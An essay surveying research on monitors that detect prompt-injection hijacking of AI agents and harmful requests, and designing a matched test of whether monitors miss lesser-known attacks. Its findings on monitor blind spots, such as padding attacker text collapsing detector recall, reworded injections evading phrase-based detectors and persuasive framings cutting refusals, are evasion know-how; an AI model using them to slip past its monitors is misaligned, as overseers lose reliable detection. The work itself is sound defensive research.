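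The cause is an input that never occurred in training. Every training session used known tools, so the detector with tool counts was never trained on a session where all the counts were zero. Standardising the inputs turns those zeros into fixed values that push the score towards "attack". In tests on a new domain, this multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every session, harmless or not. The GRU has a stored vector for "unknown tool", but no training session used it, so training never gave it a sensible value.

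Dropout largely fixes this. During training, the researchers replaced each tool name with "unknown tool" 20% of the time, so the GRU learned to work without names. Its AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 throughout. It performed no worse when all the tools were known.

Thresholds can also fail for other reasons. One detector used a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each step of a session into numbers, so an unfamiliar tool name did not produce an untrained input. When the researchers tested the detector on a domain missing from its training data, its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.106 for web tasks, and its recall fell to 0.345 for banking.

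"Rare" here describes tools, not attacks, and means absent from the detector's own training data. How well known a tool is makes no difference to the logistic regressions and the GRU, because they have no pretraining. They check whether a tool's name contains one of 14 words such as "send" or "delete", but otherwise an unfamiliar name gives them no information about what the tool does. A prompted language model can use what a name means. Hiding every tool name from AlignmentCheck, a monitor of this kind released by Meta, lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. AlignmentCheck had evidently been using prior knowledge of the names, so an obscure name might help it less.

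### A second benchmark

AgentDojo consists of recorded runs by real agents instead of synthetic sessions. The researchers used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs from five commercial models. They tested detectors trained on AgentDrift, then trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo itself and tested them on user tasks left out of that training:

| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
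|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| GRU | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift were close to chance, though most of them did well on AgentDojo when trained on it (last column). The detectors had probably learned quirks of their training data. In AgentDrift, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training but in under 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no harmless ones, so searching for those phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998.

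*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reports that one openly available detector, trained on direct prompt injections, worked only on attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Such a detector could miss a well-known attack that has been reworded as easily as an obscure one.

AlignmentCheck did much better. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, then has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It was not trained on either benchmark, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

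Its alerts are still unreliable. With its released decision rule, the Llama version caught 90% of the hijacked runs and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.096, meaning about one alert in ten would be a real attack. The Claude version's precision would be 0.32 on AgentDojo, with a wide margin of error, and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

The monitor's success suggests that broad pretraining helps a detector cope with unseen attacks, but other differences may also have contributed. AlignmentCheck doesn't read the tools' output, so it can't rely on fixed attack phrases there, and Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. The detector with the sentence encoder also used a pretrained model, and it scored 0.481. Pretraining may therefore help more when the language model is the detector than when it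 only supplies features to a classifier trained on one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues did not measure how often any attack appears in pretraining text, so their three findings don't show whether an attack's fame affects detection.

### Detecting an attack from its description

*From Description to Detection* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted monitors that were given a written description, as in the XPath example. It used attacks on 5G mobile networks, which are presumably much less famous than SQL injection. In the paper's main example, Blind DoS (denial of service), an attacker sends the network a connection request containing the temporary identifier of someone else's phone, and the network then disconnects that phone.

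In one published test, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a short description of an attack and one network message at a time, and asked whether the message was normal. The data contained 1,016 messages, including 20 attacks, 17 of which the researchers had added. The model missed all 20. When the prompt also included the previous message with the same identifier, the model caught all 20 with no false alarms. The model and the attack were the same both times, so the first failure came from missing evidence. A fake connection request looks normal unless the model can see that another phone is already using the identifier.

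The researchers also tried three other attacks with the extra message included. These are the F1 scores:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Null Cipher | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Downlink IMSI Extractor | 0 | 1.0 |
| Downlink DoS | 0 | 0 |

Both models failed on Downlink DoS, but the prompt contained too little evidence to detect it, so their failure doesn't show that the attack's obscurity mattered. The attacker blocks or drowns out the response to an authentication request, so no single message reveals the attack, and the prompt included only two messages. Dayaratne and colleagues suggest supplying a short sequence of messages in order. This could also cause errors, because widening the Blind DoS window from one recent message to two lowered Llama's F1 from 1.0 to 0.36.

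The IMSI Extractor result is more relevant to whether an attack's fame affects detection. GPT-4o detected the attack from the same kind of input, so the input must have contained enough evidence. Llama may have known too little about the attack or been worse at applying a brief description. Without counts of how often the attack appears in the models' pretraining text, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

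The study also tested what makes a description useful. Six small models each wrote 25 descriptions of Blind DoS from a research paper's account of the attack. The researchers checked each description for four key facts: which message starts the attack, that the attack involves an identifier, that the identifier belongs to a victim, and that the attacker reuses it. The monitor's F1 rose with the number of these facts included (Spearman correlation 0.72) but had almost no relation to the description's length (−0.03).

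Even the 37 descriptions with all four facts had an average F1 of 0.435, compared with 1.0 for the researchers' prompt. The researchers also stated in their prompt that the attacker's request comes with a new connection number, a detail missing from all 150 generated descriptions. This detail may explain much of the gap, though a couple of the generated descriptions scored about as high without it.

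In these results, a small model caught every case of a specialised attack when it had a good description and the right evidence, which is evidence that monitors don't inevitably miss obscure attacks. However, there was no famous attack for comparison, and 17 of the 20 cases followed the same pattern. The description was also close to a simple rule (look for an old identifier with a new connection number), and few attacks are that easy to describe.

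### Web attacks by type

In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on web attacks. Their benchmark covers SQL injection, path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people view) and server-side request forgery (making a server fetch an address the attacker chooses). The models caught 95% to 98% of 117 working attacks but also flagged 28% to 40% of 75 harmless requests. ModSecurity, a conventional firewall with fixed rules, caught 97% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless requests.

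Sun and colleagues list the attacks the models missed but don't give detection rates by attack type. The models made 18 errors between them on eight requests: four cross-site scripting, two SQL injection and two path traversal. The test included 32 SQL injections, so every model caught at least 30 of them. The paper doesn't give totals for the other types, so a fair comparison between types isn't possible.

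The researchers then asked all four models to explain those eight requests. Every model correctly named the attack type and explained it well for the six SQL injection and cross-site scripting cases, even though each had been judged not exploitable by at least one model in the detection test. So a model can recognise an attack and still not raise an alert. All four models labelled the two path traversal cases harmless when asked to explain them.

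Even a full breakdown by type wouldn't show whether an attack's fame affects detection, because all five types are well known. The detection prompt also specified which type of attack to consider. Checking for path traversal when prompted is easier than recognising it unprompted.

The study also compared plain requests with disguised ones, such as ones with parts of the text encoded. Models identified the type of 97% to 98% of the disguised requests, compared with 91% to 93% of the plain ones. The difference may have little to do with the disguises, so it may not show that unusual-looking attacks are easier to identify. Only the plain group included harmless requests (40 of them), and mistaking harmless requests for attacks was a common error.

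### Monitors that follow the model's own decision

A monitor inside a model is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared internal monitors with the models' own refusals. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful requests reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and on 536 harmless requests that looked suspicious.

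The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. For each monitor, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused, which makes the shares of harmful requests directly comparable. The figures below are medians across the models:

| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
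| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. It worked much better with activations from just before the reply than with those from the end of the request, but the scores just before the reply mostly followed the model's decision to refuse. When one model refused a request and another answered it, each model's score just before the reply tended to match its own decision, while the scores at the end of the request had little to do with that decision.

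Part of the improvement also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for set phrases, so they missed refusals that were worded differently. In a check of 135 replies that had been counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

If a model doesn't recognise a lesser-known attack, it probably won't refuse to help with it. A monitor that follows the model's decision would then miss the attack, even if it had scored well on familiar ones. Mishra and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the wording of requests, not the fame of the attacks. Wording alone had a large effect. The models refused 65% of the harmful requests with surface changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% of those framed as persuasive arguments. A comparison of famous and lesser-known attacks would therefore have to frame both in the same way, or an effect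 of wording could be mistaken for an effect of fame.

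## Running a matched test of famous and lesser-known attacks

A matched test needs attacks that differ in how often they appear in the pretraining data and in as little else as possible. It also has to vary how fully the attacks are described in the monitor's prompt, to see whether a description compensates for an attack's rarity.

### Pairing the attacks

Each pair matches a famous attack with a lesser-known one that works the same way. For SQL and XPath injection, a researcher can use the same fictional website, where the attacker types text into the login form to get in without a password. One version of the site looks up its users in an SQL database and the other in an XML file, but the mechanism and the damage are the same. The researcher then has to count mentions of each attack in an open corpus to confirm that they differ in frequency, ideally by a factor of ten or more.

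Difficulty is harder to match. The researcher can't use the monitor's own scores to match it, because the test is meant to measure the gap in those scores. One option is to have security testers judge how difficult each case is, using a reference sheet on both attacks. Without the sheet, they would find the SQL injection cases easier because they know that attack better. If they still find the XPath cases harder, the researcher replaces cases until the two sets are equally difficult.

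Each attack then appears under two prompts, one that only names the technique to watch for and one that also describes it. To keep the descriptions comparable, those for the famous and lesser-known attacks should follow the same checklist: where the attacker's text enters, which query it becomes part of, how it changes that query, and what an ordinary query looks like. This is necessary because some facts matter more than others. In the mobile-network study by Dayaratne and colleagues, descriptions that left out either the victim or the reuse of the identifier did about as well as complete ones, with an average F1 of 0.433 against 0.435. The average was 0.032 for descriptions that either left out the message that starts the attack or included little besides that message.

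The XPath description also shouldn't mention that the attack resembles SQL injection, as MITRE's catalogue entry does. That would let the monitor borrow what it knows about the famous attack. (It might be a good trick in practice, and a researcher could test it as a separate condition.)

### Harmless texts with the same vocabulary

Each attack needs a harmless counterpart that uses the same words, such as a developer's legitimate XPath query. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) shows why with a grammar test that rebuilds a standard set of sentence pairs using words from three frequency bands. The typical word in the lowest band was about 160 times rarer than the typical word in the highest. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

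Sentences with rare words were much less probable, but across seven models accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower in the rarest band than in the most common one. Rarity lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair, so looking only at the grammatical ones would have greatly overestimated the harm to accuracy. Unusual vocabulary could likewise raise or lower a monitor's scores for both attacks and harmless texts, so only the difference between the two sets of scores shows how well the monitor distinguishes them.

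White and Arase also left gaps between their frequency bands. An attack test can do the same by leaving out moderately well-known techniques, so that errors in the counts matter less.

### Invented and swapped names

The name "XPath injection" contains the familiar word "injection", so even the prompt without a description gives the monitor a strong hint. Drug names have the same problem, because their endings often indicate a class of drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached the real ending "-cillin" to an invented stem to make "dimicillin". Language models may treat this made-up drug as an antibiotic. They were more cautious when the ending was invented too, as in "dimiglimto". The researchers matched the invented parts to the originals in length and searched the web to check that the drugs didn't exist.

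Their method of separating the parts of a name works for attacks as well. The recall figures here are hypothetical:

| Name in the prompt, without a description | Recall on XPath attacks |
|---|---|
| XPath injection | 0.70 |
| Dimi injection | 0.60 |
| XPath glimto | 0.35 |
| Dimi glimto | 0.30 |

Recall is 0.40 higher with the real name than with the fully invented one. "Injection" alone accounts for 0.30 of that gain, or 75%, and "XPath" alone accounts for 0.05. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the two words occur together. A monitor with these results would be relying mostly on what it learned in training about injection in general.

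Mo and colleagues found some evidence that models rely on such hints more when a name is rare. On multiple-choice questions, the share of a drug's signal that came from its ending had a Spearman correlation of −0.21 with the drug's count in the training text of OLMo-3-7B. The correlation was weak, and it wasn't statistically significant on open-ended questions. Asking the model to explain its answers is a poor substitute for the control. In a sample of 70 real drugs that OLMo identified mainly by their endings, the model chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

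Invented names are also useful with full descriptions. If recall on XPath attacks is 0.92 with both the real name and "Dimi glimto", the description is enough by itself. If recall is lower with the invented name, the real name was adding information that the description left out.

A second control swaps the attacks' names. *You are grounded!* (2020) did this with people's first names. It filled 26 question templates with two names, swapped them, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. For attacks, the researcher labels the XPath description "SQL injection" and the SQL injection description "XPath injection". If recall rises and falls with the label, the monitor is relying on the name. Recall may drop somewhat for both attacks because a swapped prompt contradicts what the model has learned, so the comparison between them matters more than the level of recall.

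### What the results would mean

Suppose the main test produced these recalls, which are again hypothetical:

| Prompt | Famous attacks | Lesser-known attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Full description | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

With names alone, the monitor misses 30% of the lesser-known attacks and 5% of the famous ones. Adding the description lowers these rates to 8% and 4%. This pattern would suggest that the monitor can recognise the lesser-known attacks but doesn't reliably connect them with their names.

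Other results would point elsewhere:

| Recall with names only (famous, lesser-known) | Recall with descriptions (famous, lesser-known) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.71 | The monitor can't use the description, or the lesser-known cases are harder |
| 0.95, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.95 | Fame makes little difference for these attacks |
| 0.70, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.95 | The monitor gets little from either name and relies on descriptions |
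| 0.95, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.80 | The description of the lesser-known attack is wrong or misleading |

Each cell also needs a false-positive rate. If the description raised recall on XPath attacks from 0.70 to 0.92 but also raised the false-positive rate on harmless XPath queries from 0.02 to 0.30, the monitor would mainly be flagging more XPath queries, whether or not they were attacks. Dayaratne and colleagues ran five small models on the same attack with the same method. All five caught every case, but their false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 0.67, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

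If a monitor reasons before it answers, the researcher should also record how many tokens it uses. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) compared common and rare versions of the same tasks on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On an acronym task, o1 got 100% of the common version and 99.9% of the rare version right, but it used far more tokens on the rare version. A monitor with a tight token limit might not be able to use those extra tokens, so it could miss more of the lesser-known attacks even if a test with a generous limit showed no effect of fame.

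### Reporting results by frequency band

An average over all attacks can conceal the whole effect. If 95% of the test attacks are famous, with a recall of 0.98, and 5% are lesser-known, with a recall of 0.60, overall recall is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.931 + 0.030 = 0.961

A medical study offers a good model for reporting each frequency band separately. Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, removed a medical concept from a hospital note and had a program rank 5,317 candidates for the gap. Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the right concept was among the top ten. The best method scored 33.4% overall, but the figures by frequency were very different:

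| Training notes that contain the concept | Test cases | Recall@10 | Median rank of the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,641 | 7.7% | 991 |
| 3–10 | 2,739 | 16.6% | 174 |
| More than 10 | 8,429 | 43.9% | 14 |

The overall figure is closest to the top band's because that band contains two-thirds of the cases. Giving the three bands equal weight would lower it to 22.7%. Noori reported separately on 1,370 cases whose concept never occurred in the training notes, so the program could not suggest it. Counting these cases as failures lowers overall Recall@10 to 30.2%.

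Frequency here means the number of notes in the program's own training set. The method used word counts instead of a pretrained language model, so the steep rise is not evidence about the effect of pretraining frequency. An attack test can still use the same format, reporting recall, false-positive rate and the number of distinct attacks for each fame band, with unseen attacks on a separate line.

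It also helps to break results down by type of attack, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend for detectors of hijacked agents. In the grammar test, for example, the median change in accuracy from the most common words to the rarest was +0.4 points for word forms and −2.7 points for syntax. But with enough subgroups, some will show a gap by chance. To guard against this, the Holm correction compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 for three types of attack, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first value is below its limit but the second is above, so only the first gap counts as significant, although all three values are below 0.05.

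### How many attacks the test needs

For two separate groups of attacks with true recalls *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For recalls of 0.95 and 0.85,

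*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 = 137

A slightly more careful formula gives 141, so about 140 distinct attacks per group is a reasonable target. Detecting the gap of 0.25 in the hypothetical results would take only about 33 per group, while detecting the remaining gap of 0.04 would take about 550. A test with 140 could easily miss the smaller gap, so a researcher who finds no remaining gap shouldn't conclude that the description has removed it entirely.

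Analysing the attacks as matched pairs can reduce these numbers. The comparison then depends on the pairs in which the monitor catches one attack and misses the other. If it catches only the famous attack in 11% of pairs and only the lesser-known one in 1%, the gap is again 0.10, but about 92 pairs are enough to detect it.

It is tempting to reach 140 by having a language model reword a few attacks many times, but a monitor that misses an attack will often miss its paraphrases for the same reason. With *m* versions of each attack and a correlation of ρ between their results, *N* texts are worth only about

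*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent cases. Fourteen attacks in ten versions each make 140 texts. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth 140/9.1, or about 15 cases. Paraphrases do show whether a result depends on wording, so it makes sense to average over the versions of each attack and count the attack once.

The same problem arises at the level of techniques. Testing 140 XPath injections against different websites would give a precise recall for XPath injection but reveal little about lesser-known attacks in general. Measuring recall for lesser-known attacks in general requires cases from many techniques and a margin of error that reflects the number of techniques. One way to estimate that margin is to resample whole groups of related cases at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much the result varies. Noori resampled whole hospital notes. On AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues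 resampled 117 groups of runs that shared a user task, because treating their 2,686 runs as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Testing the link between representation and misses

A gap in recall between famous and lesser-known attacks wouldn't show that weak representations caused it. For that, the researcher has to measure how strongly the model represents each attack, for example by separability on passages that aren't in the test, and fit a regression across all the attacks:

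log-odds of a miss = β₀ + β₁ × strength + β₂ × facts in the description + β₃ × training coverage + β₄ × difficulty

The researcher could measure training coverage by the number of examples of each attack in the detector's training set and by how well a probe trained on the other attacks detects it. If β₁ is clearly negative, the detector misses weakly represented attacks more often than otherwise similar attacks that are strongly represented. With β₁ = −0.7, each one-unit drop in strength about doubles the odds of a miss. The researcher can then add pretraining frequency to the regression. If frequency predicts misses only when strength is left out, the result is consistent with frequency affecting detection through how strongly the model represents the attack.

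The regression may well show no relationship. Checkervarty looked for properties of activations that predict how many examples a probe needs, and none predicted this better than knowing which concept the probe was for. The strength of a single direction may matter even less for a prompted monitor.

Checkervarty also used a simpler check to estimate how well a probe could possibly do. It trained the same type of probe on the evaluation conversations themselves, always testing on a held-out fifth. The average AUROC was about 0.98 for all three concepts. The activations therefore contained enough information for a probe, so when probes trained on synthetic conversations did worse, the cause was their training data. If a probe trained directly on XPath attacks also reaches 0.98, a weak representation can't be why the deployed probe misses them. If it reaches only 0.75, the activations at that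 layer probably don't carry enough of the signal in a form the probe can read.

An experiment would be more convincing than either. The researcher could pick half of the lesser-known attacks at random and further train a copy of an open model on text about them. If strength and recall both rise for those attacks but not for the rest, too little exposure to text about them was probably limiting detection.

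### Other causes of a gap

Even careful matching leaves other possible explanations, most of which leave some trace in the results:

| Other cause | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Rare names split into more tokens | The gap shrinks among pairs with equal token counts |
| The detector had fewer training examples of the attack | Recall on a famous attack falls just as far when its examples are removed from training |
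| The input lacks the necessary evidence | Other monitors fail too, as do people who see the same input |
| The cases differ in length or format | Recall changes when the researcher pads or reformats the same attack |
| The attack texts contain telltale words | A classifier that only counts words also separates them from harmless texts |
| The harmless texts are harder for one attack | The false-positive rates differ more than the recalls |

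The length of an attack can strongly affect whether a detector catches it. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text in each hijacked session and changed nothing else. Recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033 for their detector with tool counts and from 0.682 to zero for the GRU. The detectors had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks, probably because of how the benchmark's sessions were generated. If the famous attacks in a test happened to be shorter than the lesser-known ones, detectors like these would produce a large gap unrelated to fame.

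Input format can have an equally large effect on a language model. Dayaratne and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B caught no attacks when network messages appeared as unlabelled comma-separated values, and all of them when the same values appeared in short labelled phrases.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the detector's training set lacks the attack, the remedy is to add examples of it. Judging by Checkervarty's probes, about a dozen may bring half of the possible gain. Examples of other attacks help only if they transfer to this one. If a language model writes the examples, its prompt should list the attacks one by one. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.71 even after 590 conversations when the prompt gave only a general definition of instruction following.

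If recall is poor with names but good with descriptions, as in the hypothetical results, the team should put descriptions in the monitor's prompt. This needs no training, and the team can use the checklist from the test as a template for the descriptions. It becomes awkward with hundreds of attacks, since a long prompt costs more and may distract the monitor.

Retrieval avoids the long prompt by looking up the most relevant descriptions for each request. But the lookup can fail on lesser-known attacks, which are the ones that need a description. Suppose it finds the right description for 80% of these attacks, and a wrong description doesn't lower recall. With the recalls from the hypothetical test, the monitor would catch 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 88% of them, compared with 92% if every prompt had the right description.

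What the system retrieves also matters. Noori tried to improve the ranking of medical concepts by retrieving similar hospital notes, but Recall@10 was 32.0%, slightly below the 33.4% of the best method without retrieval. Each note covered about 160 concepts on average, so most of what it contributed was irrelevant. A security team would probably do better to retrieve short entries on single attacks than whole security guides. This is still a guess, because the study did not test attacks and used neither a language model nor a full catalogue of concept definitions.

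A specialised feature dictionary is the right remedy when a probe on the raw activations detects the attack but a guard built on SAE features doesn't. If probes also fail, even when trained on good examples, a new dictionary for the same layer is unlikely to help. The team could instead try other layers, a different model, or further training on text about the attack.
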